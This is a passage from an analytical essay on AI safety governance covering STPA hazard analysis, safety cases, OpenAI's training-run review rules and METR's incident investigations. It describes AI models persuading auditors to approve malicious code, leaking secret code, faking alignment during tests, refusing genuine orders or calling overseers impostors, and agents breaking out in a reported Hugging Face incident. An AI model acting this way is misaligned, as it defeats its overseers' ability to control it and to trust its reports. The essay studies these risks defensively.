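| Aligned models, weak institutions | Misuse, careless automation and growing inequality | A few people could use obedient AI to take power, or competition could gradually remove everyone's influence. |
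| Misaligned models, sound institutions | Incidents that people can usually contain | Disputed: the precautions may or may not hold. |
| Misaligned models, weak institutions | Incidents like the one at Hugging Face, some much worse | Catastrophe is likely. |

With aligned models and weak institutions, a catastrophe could happen even if every model did what its operators wanted, and an account that considers only misaligned models would miss this possibility. The slow failures that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen this way. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) thinks slow harm of this kind is more likely than a takeover. Current agents are much more capable than they are reliable, which he thinks protects people from a takeover for now. But most ways of making AI reliable involve rebuilding human work around it, and he worries more about that than about a rebellion.

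If models are misaligned but institutions are sound, the answer depends almost entirely on capability. For AI near human ability, the joint statement gives good reasons to think that strict controls would prevent most disasters. For AI far beyond that level, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous and that current methods are very likely to produce one. In November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked developers, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" (quoted in the Hindustan Times). Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise, since they want to keep such systems from gaining that power.

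If Bensinger and colleagues are right, the model needs an explanation of its own. If a system could defeat any safeguard, the chances of access and failure would be close to 1 for careful and careless companies alike, so the company's staffing or monitoring would explain little about why the disaster happened. The risk would then be roughly the chance that someone builds the system multiplied by the chance that it has a harmful aim.

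Whether anyone builds such an agent still depends on human decisions. Bensinger and colleagues say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. So even on the most agent-centred view, institutions remain one of the causes, but the decision that matters comes earlier. If nobody could have run a test safely, it is more important to ask who allowed the company to train the model than who approved the test.

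The break-in at Hugging Face cannot settle which view is right, because it happened under weak precautions and involved agents that OpenAI could still switch off. A more informative case would be a company that used every known control and could show that its staff had responded to every alarm. If a model broke out anyway, it would be hard to explain the breakout mainly by bad management. If increasingly capable models stayed inside such controls for several years, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan. But Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Without better detection, several years without a known breakout could mean either that the controls worked or that nobody noticed them fail.

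## Can hazard analysis and alignment research be combined?

Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard-analysis method built on STAMP, to identify how a system could become unsafe before it does. Since 2025, a few AI safety researchers have tried STPA on AI agents, and AI companies have begun to borrow related ideas. These early uses make it possible to check whether the critics' methods can handle a model that works against its overseers, and whether safety researchers who adopt those methods also examine managers' decisions.

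### Four steps for a coding agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imaginary company that uses its own model to write code and run experiments. The model handles valuable secrets, and the company doesn't know whether the model is trustworthy.

The first step is to list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that the company's secret code leaks. The hazard is that the model sends the code to someone outside the company. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the model must not send the code to outsiders.

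The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what feedback each one receives. An employee assigns tasks to the model. A weaker model that the company trusts rates how suspicious the results are, and software passes the suspicious ones to a human auditor. A safety team can shut down the whole system.

The third step is to ask how each order in the diagram could be unsafe. The table paraphrases Mylius's answers for two orders, with a column for each of the four kinds of error.

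| Order | Not given | Given, with a bad result | Wrong time | Wrong length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The safety team shuts the model down | The model sends code out and the team does nothing. | The team shuts down a model that has sent nothing. | The team waits after an attempt. | The model stays off long after the team has dealt with the problem. |
| The software asks the auditor to check suspicious work | Nobody checks it. | The auditor approves malicious code. | The auditor sees the code after it has run. | Checks stay open so long that work piles up. |

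The fourth step is to look for causes. The auditor might approve malicious code because the model has talked them into it. This cause starts with the model, but it also requires that the model can send the auditor persuasive text and that nothing else checks the auditor's decisions. Persuasion is even easier if the model always deals with the same auditor.

Mylius describes a management cause for the late shutdown. The team detects an attempt to send code out but lets the model finish because the research is urgent. They believe closer monitoring will be enough, and they lack the authority to overrule the heads of research anyway. The company could fix this by letting the team stop the model without permission, but that would not address the persuaded auditor.

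On 27 June 2026, a year after Mylius published this, OpenAI's staff also saw a warning and let the work continue. OpenAI doesn't state in its report whether the staff were under pressure or lacked authority, so the resemblance may be only partial.

### Did the method find anything new?

AI companies mostly look for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that these unstructured methods miss. He took his scenario from other researchers' earlier outline of a safety argument, and thinks their argument would be stronger if it dealt with causes like the powerless safety team. But they weren't trying to list every cause, so finding ones they left out isn't a fair test of STPA. A fairer test would be for two teams to analyse the same real company, one with STPA and one without, and to see whose list better matched the next year's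 incidents.

The best evidence that STPA is practical comes from a trial at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and Google estimated that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The small amount of labor is encouraging. However, Google made the estimate with hindsight, and the trial didn't test whether STPA works on a system that tries to deceive people, as a misaligned AI might.

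Mylius acknowledges that STPA depends on the analysts' judgement and may seem slow to a company in a hurry. He doesn't claim it is the only systematic method that would find these causes. His analysis covers only the period when the model is in use. He recommends that companies start with a small trial on a real system.

Mylius's analysis covers managers' decisions, but all six losses on his list are the company's: its secrets, productivity, reputation, money, legal position and ability to operate. A break-in at another company would matter to this analysis only because it might lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity. Mylius says a full analysis could include other people's losses, such as damage to national security. Every later step depends on which losses are listed, and critics would probably want the people at risk to have a say in that choice.

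### Misalignment as an overseer's mistake

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which Steve Barrett and four co-authors published in December 2025, is mainly a list of possible causes for analysts to consider in STPA's last step. Barrett and his co-authors started with a simple arrangement in which people control a system that contains an AI, then looked for ways an AI could make each part of that arrangement fail.

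Some of the causes lie with people. They may never have set a safety rule, or a government may relax one after several years without an accident, even if the lack of accidents was luck. People may know they should switch the AI off but be unwilling to because their business relies on it. Other causes lie with the AI, which may act too fast for anyone to respond, or reject a genuine order by claiming the person giving it is an impostor.

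Their treatment of misalignment is the most useful part of their work for this dispute. STAMP traces many accidents to a controller's false beliefs. Suppose a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests. Its overseers conclude that it is aligned and choose safeguards suited to an aligned model. An alignment researcher would call this deceptive alignment, and a system-safety engineer would say that the controllers have a false belief about what they are controlling. Both are right. The researcher would try to train a model that doesn't deceive, while the engineer would also ask why the company chose safeguards that depend on the tests being right.

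Barrett and his co-authors also include a case in which the AI refuses an order because it understands the system better than its overseers and can tell that obeying would be dangerous. The overseers have lost control even though the AI is doing what they would want if they knew more.

The authors tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chats and flags possible bomb threats. They found the list easy to use, and many entries applied. But they were testing their own work and didn't compare it with any other method.

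Their study covers little about management. It includes managers and regulators as reasons why a safety rule might be missing, but they deliberately left the higher levels of control out of the detailed analysis. They also left out training and systems in which several agents interact, so the study would miss much of what happened at Hugging Face.

They leave open whether the approach would work for AGI. In its favour, they point out that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands of people who together are far more intelligent than any one person. They concede that an AI might deceive its overseers faster and on a larger scale than employees could. If nobody could control a planned system, they think the analysis might still help by showing its designers that they shouldn't build it.

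### What is a safety case?

A hazard analysis lists dangers, but someone still has to decide whether a company has dealt with them well enough to go ahead. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend basing that decision on a safety case, a document setting out why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. A safety case contains an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for each step, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Typically the developer writes it, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision.

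Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain assumed its system was safe unless shown otherwise, so it treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to continue.

One of Buhl and colleagues' example objectives is that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million a year. A good record could never establish this, because it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was that low. The developer instead has to argue, for example, that the model isn't capable of causing such an event, and support that argument with tests of the relevant abilities.

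Mylius explains how to build a safety case from an STPA. The main claim, that the system is safe enough to use, rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, unsafe orders and their causes, which are supported by evidence that the company has dealt with each cause. One branch might end with tests of whether a model can persuade auditors, and another with records of the safety team stopping an urgent project. The safety case therefore covers both the model and the managers, whereas one that relied only on tests of the model's abilities would leave out the managers.

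Buhl and colleagues cite Leveson herself as a critic of safety cases. The critics say that safety cases may give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues also report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### Who can stop a training run?

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), in August 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until it had more evidence of alignment. On 29 September, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to write a safety case before any such run of a frontier model.

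*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how this would work. Several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody confirmed a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

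This proposal applies to managers more directly than either STPA study does. In *AI 2027*, four of the ten committee members voted to stop using Agent-4 and lost, whereas under OpenAI's rule one vote would have been enough. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and the head of research might both review the run and help lead it. Reviewers also need to know what has gone wrong. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't heard about the agents' message board.

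The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The break-in at Hugging Face came from a test of hacking ability, so the proposal wouldn't have required a safety case for that test. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, didn't know whether the plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement.

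OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before its public release. Restarting a test during the research stage, as OpenAI did on 7 July, might still not require a review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may look at these decisions, but under the *Preparedness Framework* it only makes recommendations on safeguards, which the company's leaders can reject.

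OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. This addresses the problem of slow shutdowns, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when nobody ordered a shutdown.

### What would METR's investigators ask?

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR (2026) collected these from published reports, private reports by companies and its own tests, so there are many incidents to investigate, but the total doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

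METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" led to the behaviour and how they arose. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether copies of the model colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. They might also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

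Most of these questions are about the model. Asking which safeguards were active can help identify the people who chose them, and interviews with staff could reveal more. But the list doesn't include who approved the test, what warnings they had received or who could have stopped it. The August investigation was even narrower because it left out OpenAI's response.

Engineers have used CAST, STAMP's companion method for investigating accidents, to study the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Mylius points out that CAST uses the same diagram as STPA, so a company that had already done an STPA could start an investigation quickly. METR's questions would be a good way to examine the model's part in the diagram, and CAST would add similar questions about everyone above the model. For the restart on 7 July, investigators would ask what the people who approved it believed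 about the agents, and why nobody had told them about the message board.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) bases its approach on incident reporting in aviation and healthcare, where organisations also record near misses. The failed attempt by the agents at OpenAI to reach the internet on 8 May, two months before the attack, would have counted as a near miss.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

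A safety case has to specify a setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, defines one as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". This is a problem for general-purpose models, and it is why Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. In his view, engineers have to start with the safety goals of a whole system, such as a hospital that must not give patients the wrong dose, and work out what the model must do from there. A company that sells a model for every purpose has no such system to start from, so it can't identify all the hazards or claim to have prevented them.

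He asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers, "In some ways, yes," which is a milder conclusion than the word "oxymoron" suggests.

Developers start from a few very bad outcomes and test whether the model could help to cause them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case can cover a model that many people use in open-ended ways, not just one specific use.

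This reasoning is sound for a particular harm. A company that makes plastic knives can't predict everything children will do with them, but it can show that the knives are too blunt to cut skin. Dobbe would therefore be wrong to say that nobody can rule out even one hazard without a defined use.

The developers' approach rules out only the harms they have thought to test for. OpenAI prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A government's slowly growing dependence on AI probably wouldn't count as measurable, and a single wrong drug dose wouldn't be severe enough. So a company could have good evidence that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon and still not have shown that the model is safe.

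The argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm also fails once the model is capable enough. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026, OpenAI decided its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. For a model like that, a developer has to show either that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. How well safeguards work also depends on who uses the model and what it can access, which is the context that Dobbe says is missing, so his argument gets stronger as models become more capable.

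Mylius's example suggests a partial solution. He didn't need to know which tasks employees would give the model, because he knew what it had access to. A company can limit a model's access even if it can't predict its uses. Limiting access is easiest inside the company, because once the model is on sale, customers can connect it to patient records or a power station's controls without telling the developer. The hospital or power company would then need its own safety case, and might find it much easier to write one for the kind of simpler system Dobbe recommends.

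Some developers now accept part of Dobbe's view. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each threshold. But they would base the thresholds mainly on how well a model predicts text, together with other tests, while Dobbe would base them on where people use the model.
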